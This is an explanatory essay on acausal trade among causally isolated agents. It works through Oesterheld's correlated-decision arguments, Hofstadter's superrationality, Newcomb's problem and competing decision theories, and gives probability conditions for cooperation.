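Causally isolated agents may still be able to help each other. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and interesting experiences. It lives where both are plentiful, but where there is also a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. In his example, the first agent can add 1 to its own goal or 100 to the goals of agents elsewhere. If each works in its own region for the other's goal, both do much better, and nothing has to pass between the regions.

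This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent would do better still by accepting help and giving none. *Acausal trade* is cooperation in which each isolated agent benefits the other because it predicts that the other does the same. It makes sense only for agents who care about places they can never visit. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* responds to doubts that agents would care about such places by arguing that people already care about suffering in distant countries, and even about the suffering of people who died long ago.

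Physics allows causally isolated agents to exist. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) defines the particle horizon as the sphere containing all the matter whose influence, travelling no faster than light, could have reached us by now. Signals from beyond it may still reach us later, so an agent there is strictly isolated only if space expands fast enough that its signals never arrive. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilisation spreads between galaxies at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of its final volume can never signal the home galaxy. According to *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016), if our universe is one bubble among many, we cannot observe the others unless one has collided with ours.

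Some writers use "acausal trade" more loosely. Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, compares playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against your copy in the next room with playing against your copy in the next universe. You will meet the copy in the next room afterwards, and it can reward or punish you. Only the game against the copy in the next universe involves isolated agents, and Armstrong calls that case "fully" acausal.

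### The signal each method needs

Each way of tying displayed code to running code has a step that isolated agents can't carry out.

| Method | What has to travel |
|---|---|
| Listing | The text, from its author to the reader |
| Black-box test | An input to the agent, and its output back to the tester |
| Remote attestation | A fresh challenge to the chip, and a signed report back |
| Proof of inference | The commitment and the proof, from the prover to the verifier |
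| Smart contract | Messages and deposits from both agents to one network of computers |
| Joint construction | Both agents' instruments and resources to one building site |

Better cryptography can make a message harder to forge or easier to check, but the message still has to reach the other agent. A trusted go-between can't solve this, because if someone could carry a report from one agent to the other, the two would not be isolated.

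Agents with a shared past could check each other's programs before they part. Suppose two ships from Olson's civilisation do this at the dock and then leave in opposite directions, until the expansion of space separates them for good. Each knows what the other was running at departure. But either can rewrite its program afterwards, and the probability $d$ that the other notices is zero. With the payoffs used earlier, a ship then does best to keep its old program only if rewriting it reduces its payoff by at least 1.

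### When only one agent can read the other

Contact can also be one-way. An agent that lived long ago may have left records that a later agent can read, but the later agent cannot affect the earlier one.

The later agent can use several of the methods in the table. It can read a listing and check a proof of inference, and if the records include a complete program, it can test its own copy of that program. It can also read an old attestation report, though it can't send the chip a new challenge. Often it won't need any of these methods, because it can see what the earlier agent did. Oesterheld notes that in that case, only the agent that can't observe the other needs a model of it.

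The earlier agent has no way to check its reader. Suppose the reader defects if it finds that the earlier agent defected, and cooperates with probability $r$ if it finds that the earlier agent cooperated. The earlier agent gets 0 by defecting and, on average, $2r - (1-r) = 3r - 1$ by cooperating, so cooperating is better if $r$ is above 1/3. But a reader who finds cooperation gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so the earlier agent needs some reason to expect the reader to act on more than self-interest. It could leave behind a machine that rewards only readers who cooperate, but then it has to predict whether the reader will leave the machine alone.

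Reading the other agent's choice can even make cooperation harder. In a game Oesterheld adapts from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people who think alike each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. If all of them give, each gets $38, and if all of them take, each gets $5. A player who treats their own choice as evidence of the others' choices therefore has a reason to give. Oesterheld then adds a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly and tells each player what the others will do. A player who has heard the forecast learns almost nothing more from their own choice, and taking earns them $5 more than giving, whatever the forecast was. The players can avoid this by committing to give before they hear the forecast. A reader of old records could likewise commit to cooperate before opening them, but the earlier agent would have to predict that commitment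 too.

Acausal trade can look easier than it is in cases where influence runs one way. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) describes a student of history who learns of a civilisation that cared about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. The student infers that its descendants would still send $50 to a chosen charity if someone put an apple in the right spot. One commenter objected that the descendants can check for the apple, so the apple causes the donation. If they couldn't check, they could only predict whether the student would place it, and the student would have a reason to place it only if that prediction somehow depended on what the student really does.

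### Proving what a program does

Isolated agents can still prove theorems about programs. Levine presents the cooperation of two FairBots as a fact about two programs, provable in Peano Arithmetic. The proof doesn't depend on where anyone runs the programs, so an isolated agent could write down the same two programs and prove the same theorem.

Whether the distant agent is one of those programs, however, is a question about what exists in a particular place, like how many moons a planet there has. The axioms of arithmetic are consistent with either answer, so no proof from them can settle it. In Tennenholtz's game, the referee gave each program the other's actual text, so a theorem about that text was also a theorem about the opponent. An isolated agent has to make up the text, so a theorem about that text may not apply to the distant agent.

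The same goes for simulation. Suppose player 1 guesses that player 2 runs program $p$, runs $p$ a thousand times on its own computer, and sees it cooperate every time. Player 1 has good evidence about what $p$ does, but no evidence that player 2 runs it. Player 1 could even produce a valid proof of inference for $p$, but the proof would have no connection to player 2.

In terms of probability, player 1 needs

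$$\Pr(\text{2 cooperates}) = \sum_{p} \Pr(\text{2 runs } p) \times \Pr(p \text{ cooperates}).$$

A proof or a simulation can move the second factor to 0 or 1 for any program that player 1 thinks of, but it does not change the first factor.

The second factor also depends on another guess. A program such as DupocBot cooperates only after it proves something about player 1's program, which it has not received either. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 2 is such a program, and a 10% chance that such a program has guessed player 1's code correctly. Cooperating then has a 1% chance of earning anything in return. If player 1 gains 3 from the other's help and loses 1 by helping, it expects to gain 0.03 and lose 1. With Oesterheld's ratio of 100 to 1, it would just break even.

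Even 10% may be far too high. Another commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* complained that most writing on the subject assumes two agents who can model each other in detail, although neither has any description of whom to model. There are more candidates than atoms in the visible universe, and many of them want opposite things. This seems a sound objection to trading with one particular program. The usual replies don't try to identify a single partner. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) suggests working out what such agents as a whole would value and providing that.

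Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses probabilities to represent what agents don't know about each other. Each agent has a *type*, which covers its values and circumstances, and $p(t' \mid t)$ is the probability that an agent of type $t$ assigns to any other agent being of type $t'$. This probability also reflects doubts about whether the others reason in the way the trade requires.

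The gains can shrink very fast as this number falls. In one of Treutlein's examples, a large universe contains two types of agent, who can each spend resources on either type's goals. Value grows with the square root of the resources spent, so four times the resources produce only twice the value. The best symmetric deal raises the value each type expects by about 41% if it thinks that half of the other agents are of the opposite type, but by only about 0.6% if it thinks that a tenth are. Help from the other type is then rarer, so each type also gives less in exchange. The gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Agents in contact could arrange an inspection to raise the probability, but isolated agents can only think harder about the evidence they already have.

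### Whether acausal trade needs shared source code

Unlike the program-game results, the definitions of acausal trade don't require two agents to read each other's code. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* requires only that each agent can benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, and it doesn't mention code.

LessWrong lists four ways an agent might make the prediction. It could know or guess the other's source code, know that the other thinks in a similar way, simulate or analyse the other, or know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with certain goals and a use for resources. Oesterheld likewise says that the agents need models of each other, and gives source code as one example. He considers cooperation between agents who think alike a special case that is easier to apply, because similarity links the two choices directly and neither agent has to model the other in detail.

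Isolated agents can, at best, predict each other well, so LessWrong's entry goes too far when it says that each agent will "know", at least probabilistically, whether the other cooperates.

The mathematics depends on source code more than the definitions do. Two agents that predict each other face the same regress as two programs that simulate each other. Oesterheld answers this problem with theorems by LaVictoire and colleagues and by Critch. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch adds that agents can reason about each other with much less computation than nested simulations would take. But the theorems assume that each agent has the other's exact source code. They show that two such agents could cooperate, but not how well agents would do with only a rough model of each other.

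### What isolation removes

Isolation also removes the kinds of deception that verification is meant to catch. An isolated agent can't show anyone a false program, and it gains nothing by looking cooperative because nobody is watching. Oesterheld adds that an agent that only pretends to cooperate should expect similar agents elsewhere to be pretending too.

There is also no moment after inspection when an agent could rewrite its code. One objection discussed on LessWrong is that an agent could back out at the last moment, once the other has committed. The reply is that a good enough predictor would foresee this too. Isolated agents don't share a last moment anyway, because neither ever sees the other commit.

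Each agent therefore has to predict the other's final action, after any change of mind and any rewriting of its code. If an owner can replace the distant agent's code, a correct guess about the code is not enough, and the prediction has to cover the owner's actions too.

The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues about undetectable deviations still applies, because predicting a program is not the same as observing it. An isolated agent observes nothing, whichever program the other runs, so every deviation is undetectable and mutual defection is again the only pure equilibrium outcome. Similarly, under the ordinary notion of equilibrium in Treutlein's model, each agent simply pursues its own values in its own region.

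The theorem measures what player 1 would gain by switching programs while player 2's action stays the same. Defenders of acausal trade reject this step and argue that player 1 should instead consider what its own choice indicates about player 2's. Treutlein uses the *dependency equilibrium*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2007. It is a joint belief about everyone's actions in which each action that a player might take is the best one, given what taking it would indicate about the others. Mutual cooperation qualifies if each player is confident that the other will choose as it does, because each then expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. The definition does not require that confidence to be justified or to come from any particular source.

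## What isolated agents can infer about each other

A player confident that the other will choose as it does expects to do better by cooperating than by defecting. An isolated player can't get that confidence from anything the other sends. Philosophers and decision theorists have tried to derive such confidence from the similarity of the players' reasoning, from correlations between decisions across a large universe, and from theories about which kinds of agents tend to arise.

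### How closely the choices must be linked

Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 cooperates given that player 1 does, and $q$ the probability that player 2 cooperates given that player 1 defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, player 1 gets 2 or −1 by cooperating and 3 or 0 by defecting. It therefore expects $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ from cooperating and $3q$ from defecting. Cooperating is better if $3p - 1 > 3q$, that is, if

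$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Oesterheld shows that, in general, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when $p - q$ exceeds the helper's loss (here 1) divided by the other player's gain (here 3). In his example, each player is 80% likely to do what the other does, so $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$. Player 1 then expects 1.4 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting.

Now suppose $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.85$. Player 2 is very likely to cooperate, but player 1 does better to defect (an expected 2.55 instead of 1.85). With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0$, player 1 does better to cooperate (0.2 instead of 0), even though player 2 will probably defect. Player 1 therefore needs evidence that player 2's choice is correlated with its own, which is different from evidence that player 2 is cooperative. DupocBot's code provides this evidence to anyone who can read it, because DupocBot cooperates with programs it can prove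 will cooperate and defects against the rest.

An isolated player might instead estimate the probability $s$ that the other reasons as it does. Suppose that players who reason alike make the same choice with probability $a$, and that a player 2 who reasons differently cooperates with probability $c$ whatever player 1 does. Then $p = sa + (1-s)c$ and $q = s(1-a) + (1-s)c$, so

$$p - q = s(2a - 1).$$

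The value of $c$ makes no difference. If players who reason alike always agree, player 1 should cooperate when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that player 2 reasons as it does. If they agree 90% of the time, the chance has to be above about 42%. If they agree two thirds of the time or less, no chance is high enough.

### Reasoning that leads both to the same answer

LaVictoire and colleagues trace the argument from similar reasoning to Anatol Rapoport, who held in the 1960s that two players should be able to cooperate if each knows the other is rational. Hofstadter (1985) called such players *superrational* in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns. His argument, first published in June 1983, goes as follows.

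1. Both players face the same problem, have the same information and decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to both, just as two children who divide 507 by 13 both get 39.
3. So either both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each player does better if both cooperate, so reasoning dictates cooperation.

If the argument is right, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0. Hofstadter does not claim that one player influences the other. He imagines someone who is about to seal the answer 49 in an envelope, notices the mistake and changes it to 39. The correction changes what this person believes about the answers in other people's envelopes, but not the answers themselves. Hofstadter thinks a player should cooperate even if the others' sealed choices are already on the table.

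Douglas Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, who each made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

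Some of those who cooperated had other reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather fall for a swindle than carry one out. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were. But he had chosen the players himself and sent them identical letters, so he knew far more about their similarity than an isolated agent could know about a distant one, and they still didn't all make the same choice.

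Superrational players must also rely on each other to rely on each other, and so on. Hofstadter describes how doubt can spread through this chain in a game invented by Bob Wolf. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that somebody might waver starts to waver too, then realises that the others are probably having the same thought. If the others decide independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff only if each of them holds back with a probability of at least 89%.

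A player with only one counterpart has fewer agents to doubt, but the two can still choose differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who estimates $s$ at 35% may cooperate while a player who follows the same rule but estimates $s$ at 30% defects.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) defended a similar idea, which he called subjunctive reciprocity. If defecting is the right choice for one player, it is also the right choice for another in the same position. One player's cooperation can therefore be a means to the other's without causing it. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued that machines can make choices even in a deterministic universe. On this view, an agent can choose even though its program already determines what it will do.

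According to LessWrong, Drescher's approach only works if the agents are identical or at least similar, so that each can predict the other from facts about itself. An isolated agent knows its own reasoning very well, but it can't inspect the other agent to find out how similar they are.

### Correlated decisions

Oesterheld allows for degrees of similarity. Two near-copies who differ in one childhood memory, or who read the same letter in different fonts, will very probably choose alike, but the link between their choices weakens as the differences begin to affect their reasoning. He calls two choices correlated if learning one would give someone uncertain about both evidence about the other. A record of past choices may not show this correlation. If two similar agents always cooperate, the record has no variation from which to measure it.

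Suppose an agent considers every share of cooperators from 0% to 100% equally likely and treats its own choice as a random sample of one. Laplace's rule of succession then gives $p = 2/3$ and $q = 1/3$. The difference is exactly 1/3, so the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If it has already seen two others cooperate and five defect, as Hofstadter had after the first seven replies, $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.3, so defecting is better. As Oesterheld points out, the more an agent knows about the others, the less it learns from its own choice.

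An agent that treats its own choice as a random sample of agents' choices probably overestimates what it can infer about others, because agents choose for reasons. Oesterheld points out that doing something for a particular reason is no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason or have never thought of it. An agent that cooperates because of an argument about correlated decisions learns something about agents that consider such arguments, but little about the rest.

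Experiments on people give mixed evidence of such reasoning. In one that Oesterheld cites, 97% of participants defected when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. This pattern fits people who treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's until they learn what it was, though the usual explanation is irrationality. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in daily life. If he is right, the choice of someone who takes the argument seriously is weak evidence about the average person, and probably weaker evidence about a mind that evolved elsewhere.

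He replies that very different minds can use the same decision theory (a rule for choosing among actions) and still want different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, for example, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decisions but have very different values. Trade between isolated agents needs this combination, because a distant agent with the same values would pursue them even without a trade.

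The reply makes a link between unlike minds plausible, but it doesn't show that the link is strong. In one illustration, Oesterheld supposes that an agent's cooperation makes each correlated agent only 1% more likely to cooperate, and he relies on there being a billion such agents. With a single counterpart, a 1% difference justifies cooperating only if the agent would gain more than 100 times as much from being helped as it gives up by helping.

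Treutlein shows that if the players' choices are independent, a dependency equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium, so both defect. If the choices may depend on each other, he proves that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation then both qualify, so a player cannot tell from the definition which to expect.

### What kinds of agents tend to arise

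Player 1 could also reason about the processes that produce agents. Oesterheld suggests starting from humans and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would favour the same traits elsewhere. He proposes this mainly as a way to learn what distant agents value, but he also applies evolutionary reasoning to how they decide. He imagines a planet where near-copies of creatures regularly appear, play games like the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and reproduce in proportion to their winnings. Creatures that cooperate with their near-copies and defect against everyone else leave more offspring there than creatures that always defect.

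A similar argument on LessWrong applies to machines. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligent agent might conclude that other superintelligent agents tend to exist. It could then ask which program would best serve a given goal across all the environments where the program might run. If that program trades with isolated agents, the agent has some reason to expect such programs elsewhere.

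This evidence is thin, because we know of only one planet with intelligent life. Oesterheld warns against inventing evolutionary stories that make human habits look universal, and notes that many agents elsewhere may be AI systems or simulated brains instead of evolved creatures. Evolution on the imaginary planet also favours cooperation only with neighbours whose success affects a creature's offspring. He doubts that creatures no more capable than humans could help anyone's genes elsewhere in the universe, so natural selection would do little to favour cooperation with isolated agents.

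Even a reliable theory might not give player 1 a reason to cooperate. If evolution tends to make intelligent creatures kind, $p$ and $q$ both rise, as in the example with 0.95 and 0.85, and player 1 still does better by defecting. Player 1 needs a theory which predicts that similar agents tend to make the same choice.

### Why decision theorists disagree about the link

Even if player 1 knows that $p - q$ is above 1/3, decision theorists disagree about whether this gives the player a reason to cooperate.

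The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it has put $1 million inside. Otherwise it has left that box empty. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box almost always find the million. According to Fourny (2017), taking both boxes treats the choice as independent of the past, while taking only the closed box rejects that independence.

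The Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, as Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). The other player's choice corresponds to the contents of the closed box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. Lewis considered defecting rational.

*Causal decision theory* supports his conclusion. In this theory, an action's value depends only on what it causes, and player 1 can't affect player 2's choice. The probability $u$ that player 2 cooperates is therefore the same whichever action player 1 considers. Cooperating is worth $3u - 1$ and defecting $3u$, so defecting is always better by 1. On this view, cooperating gives player 1 evidence that player 2 will cooperate but doesn't improve the outcome.

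*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected result given that one takes it, so it uses $p$ and $q$. Its supporters appeal to the case of an exact copy. Two deterministic copies in identical situations can't choose differently, so Oesterheld argues that the real choice is between both cooperating and both defecting. Leslie (1991) imagines that he has a double in the other half of the universe. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double does too. He calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, which isn't true causation but is just as good for getting things done.

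Critics reply that following correlations can be foolish. In an example by Yudkowsky, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. This is because a gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Chewing itself lowers the risk. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, and among people without it, 8% and 11% do. Anyone who knows this should chew gum, even though chewing is evidence of having the gene.

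Oesterheld gives two replies. First, the gene probably works by making people want gum. Someone who decides by reasoning about the study isn't acting on that desire, so their decision is weak evidence about their genes. Second, the gene causes the choice, whereas two similar players make the same choice because they work through the same reasoning.

*Functional decision theory* builds on this difference. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running, and evaluates each option by what would follow if the procedure output it. An agent following the theory would therefore chew gum and cooperate with a copy. It would also ignore a statistical link, such as the one in the calculation with Laplace's rule, unless the link came from shared reasoning. In this theory, $p$ is the probability that player 2 cooperates if the procedure outputs "cooperate", and $q$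 is the probability that player 2 cooperates if it outputs "defect".

No experiment can settle the dispute. If a player cooperates with a copy and wins, a causal theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have scored higher. Yudkowsky argues, in a passage Oesterheld quotes, that the theories differ on the results of choices that nobody made.

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, tries to account for both the intuition to take one box and the intuition to take two. He argues that one should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if it occurs once. Isolated agents never see each other's earlier choices, so they can't reward or punish each other even when the game repeats, and the argument for the one-shot game seems to apply to them.

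Because of this dispute, player 1 must also infer which decision theory player 2 follows. If player 2 follows causal decision theory, it defects whatever player 1 does, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0 and even an evidential player 1 should defect. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

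Causal theorists do cooperate if someone is going to copy them tomorrow, because committing to cooperate today causes the copies to cooperate. For the same reason, a causal theorist would approve of installing the same cooperative program on two ships before they part forever. This reasoning does not extend to a counterpart who already exists and whom player 1 has never been able to affect.

### Backing out at the last moment

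Suppose player 1 follows the argument for cooperation, concludes that a similar player 2 will follow it too, and then defects at the last moment to get 3 instead of 2.

Hofstadter's reply, unlike LessWrong's, doesn't depend on a good predictor. He discusses players who resolve to follow the roll of a die and then ignore a bad roll. In his view they never decided to follow the die, because their actions, not their earlier resolutions, reveal what they decided. Likewise, $p$ and $q$ concern player 1's final action. If a clever thought leads player 1 to back out, it probably leads a player who thinks the same way to back out too, and both get 0.

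Player 1 can't escape by making an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who wants the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis has a selfish reason to favour that rule, but a similar player called Dana has the same kind of reason to exempt herself. If Dennis acts on his reason, he should expect Dana to act on hers.

These replies work only if the similarity extends to the last step. Suppose both players deliberate alike and reach the same provisional decision 90% of the time, but each then acts on an impulse unrelated to the other's. Once player 1 has provisionally decided to cooperate, its final action gives it no further evidence about player 2. If player 2's impulses rarely change its mind, $p$ and $q$ are both close to 0.9, and player 1 does better by defecting (about 2.7) than by cooperating (about 1.7). An owner who can override an agent's decision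 has the same effect as an impulse, because even if the distant agent reasons exactly as player 1 does, its owner may not.

Hofstadter suggests a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result, so a player has no time to reconsider. An isolated agent could use a similar device to make its decision final. The other agent can't see this device, but may be building its own for the same reasons.

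### A partner that predicts badly or ignores its prediction

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1987 to players who assume that their opponents think as they do. LaVictoire and colleagues quote his comparison of such players to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Binmore thought a rational player must consider other hypotheses about its opponents and exploit their mistakes.

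This is a good objection to assuming that $s$ is 1, as the argument from common rationality does. Cooperation is still possible at lower values, since the condition already allows for opponents who think differently. But the objection means that player 1 has to defend its estimate of $s$ against every other hypothesis about player 2, without having observed player 2.

Prediction can replace similarity if player 2 predicts player 1's choice and matches it. Suppose the prediction is right with probability $a$, whatever player 1 chooses, and player 2 always acts on it. The formula $s(2a-1)$ then applies with $s = 1$, so player 1 should cooperate only if $a$ is above 2/3. If player 2 can only guess, it is right half the time, so $p$ and $q$ are equal and player 1 should defect. According to LessWrong, acausal trade works only between agents who can predict each other. If one agent is foolish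 enough to defect and the other foresees it, neither cooperates.

An accurate predictor may also ignore what it predicts. Let $r$ be the probability that player 2 makes the move it predicts from player 1, and suppose it otherwise defects. The difference $p - q$ is then $r(2a-1)$, so even if player 2 predicts with 99% accuracy, player 1 should cooperate only if $r$ is above 34%.

Once player 2 is almost sure that player 1 will cooperate, it does better by defecting, so it is tempted to ignore the prediction. Someone who reads an earlier agent's records is tempted for the same reason.

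Oesterheld answers that player 2 should be *updateless*, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning the prediction. He illustrates this with a predictor that tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, when keeping the $100 would leave it better off.

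An updateless player 2 would likewise return player 1's cooperation if matching player 1's choice had looked like the best policy in advance. Matching looks best only if player 1's choice depends on whether player 2 follows that policy, so each player has to predict the other's policy as well as its action. Oesterheld expects agents that accept non-causal reasoning to commit themselves to being updateless. That is plausible for agents that have thought the problem through, but player 1 can't infer from player 2's skill at prediction that player 2 has made this commitment. A capable agent has reasons to predict others well whatever its goals, even if it means to exploit them.
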